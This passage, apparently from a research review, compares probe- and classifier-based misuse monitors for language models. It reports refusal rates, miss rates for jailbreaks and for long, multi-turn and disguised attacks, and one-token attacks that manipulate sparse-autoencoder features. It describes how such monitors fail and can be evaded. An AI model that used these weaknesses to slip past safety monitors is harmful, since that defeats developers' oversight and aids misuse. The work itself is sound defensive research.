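| System | Computation, relative to first generation | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
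| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from a single vulnerability. If the system with the probe were only as robust as the one in the row above, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. The system with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The 0.38% refusal rate that the paper uses for comparison comes from an earlier publication.

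In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attacker in this programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all eight questions. Attackers in the programme didn't find one for the system with two classifiers either, but outside experts later found some.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two together worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

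### Long conversations and unfamiliar attacks

A probe can fail on inputs unlike its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind using requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

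Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The table compares a simple linear probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt.

| Inputs | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
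| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
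| Missed: attacks disguised by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Taking a maximum can cause false positives, because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. One probe that used the single highest token score caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

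Kramár and colleagues also solved the problem by training on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error estimates were imprecise. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the last row of the table supports this.

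Newer probes also track what came earlier in a session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary at each token. They trained it on over a million passages from long sessions in which Beam or another model used software tools. A language model had labelled each passage as harmful or harmless.

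With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. Part of this gap arose because the probe flagged passages more readily, including 10.8% of harmless ones, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The results were much closer for whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 92.6% and flagged 5.9%. The probe's main advantages are that it needs little computation and can locate the harm within a session. Running on an extra processor, it reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

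The false alarm rate depended heavily on the source of the data. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, but 19% of harmless sessions from a company that specialises in attacks. Both the probe and the language models became less accurate later in long sessions. In 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alert came after the first harmful passage, and in another 168 there was no alert.

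Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it, which lowered the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it, a weakness shared by most tests of image and malware detectors. Anthropic's trial is a harder test because people attacked the complete system and could change their approach after each failure.

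### Signals and readable features

The systems at Anthropic and Google use probes to read a language model's internal signals. When a probe flags a request or gives an uncertain result, the system calls a second language model. Neither system produces an explanation for a person to check. This is reasonable for blocking requests within seconds, but the developer doesn't learn what the probe responds to, which could be a superficial feature of the training data.

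A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to indicate harmless requests but in fact responded to the formatting of academic publications. This formatting was more common among the harmless examples in the synthetic training data. The finding allowed the researchers to write harmful prompts that misled both a classifier based on the autoencoder's features and one based on raw activations.

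This suggests building the probe on sparse-autoencoder features, so that people can interpret the features it uses. Doing so need not reduce accuracy. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), probes that used each feature's highest activation in a text outperformed probes on raw activations.

The features may be easy to manipulate, however. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Their attacks could change or add only one token in a prompt. They compared the k most active features before and after the change using

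overlap = (number of features in both sets) / k.

Some attacks aimed to minimize this overlap, while others aimed to make a prompt's features resemble those of an unrelated text, or to switch a chosen feature on or off. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between two unrelated texts. Across four datasets, most kinds of attack could manipulate the features effectively while hardly affecting the language model's own activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

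The model's own activations stay stable when small edits to a prompt change the autoencoder's features, which suggests that much of the fault lies in the autoencoder. Li and colleagues assume that such edits change the meaning only slightly. This is not always true of prompts with 5 to 30 tokens, where a single token can change the meaning and the features should then change too. But a large change in meaning should also have changed the model's activations.

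The autoencoder's selection rule may be part of the cause. Suppose it keeps the two strongest of three features, with strengths of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. Raising the third by only 0.02, to 0.51, makes it replace the second and cuts the overlap with the original selection from 1 to 0.5. Saliency maps can reverse similarly where two linear regions of a ReLU network meet.

A probe on raw activations avoids this sudden switching, so the same one-token changes should affect it less. Li and colleagues aimed their attacks at the autoencoder's features, however, so their results don't show that a probe would be safer against an attacker who targets it.
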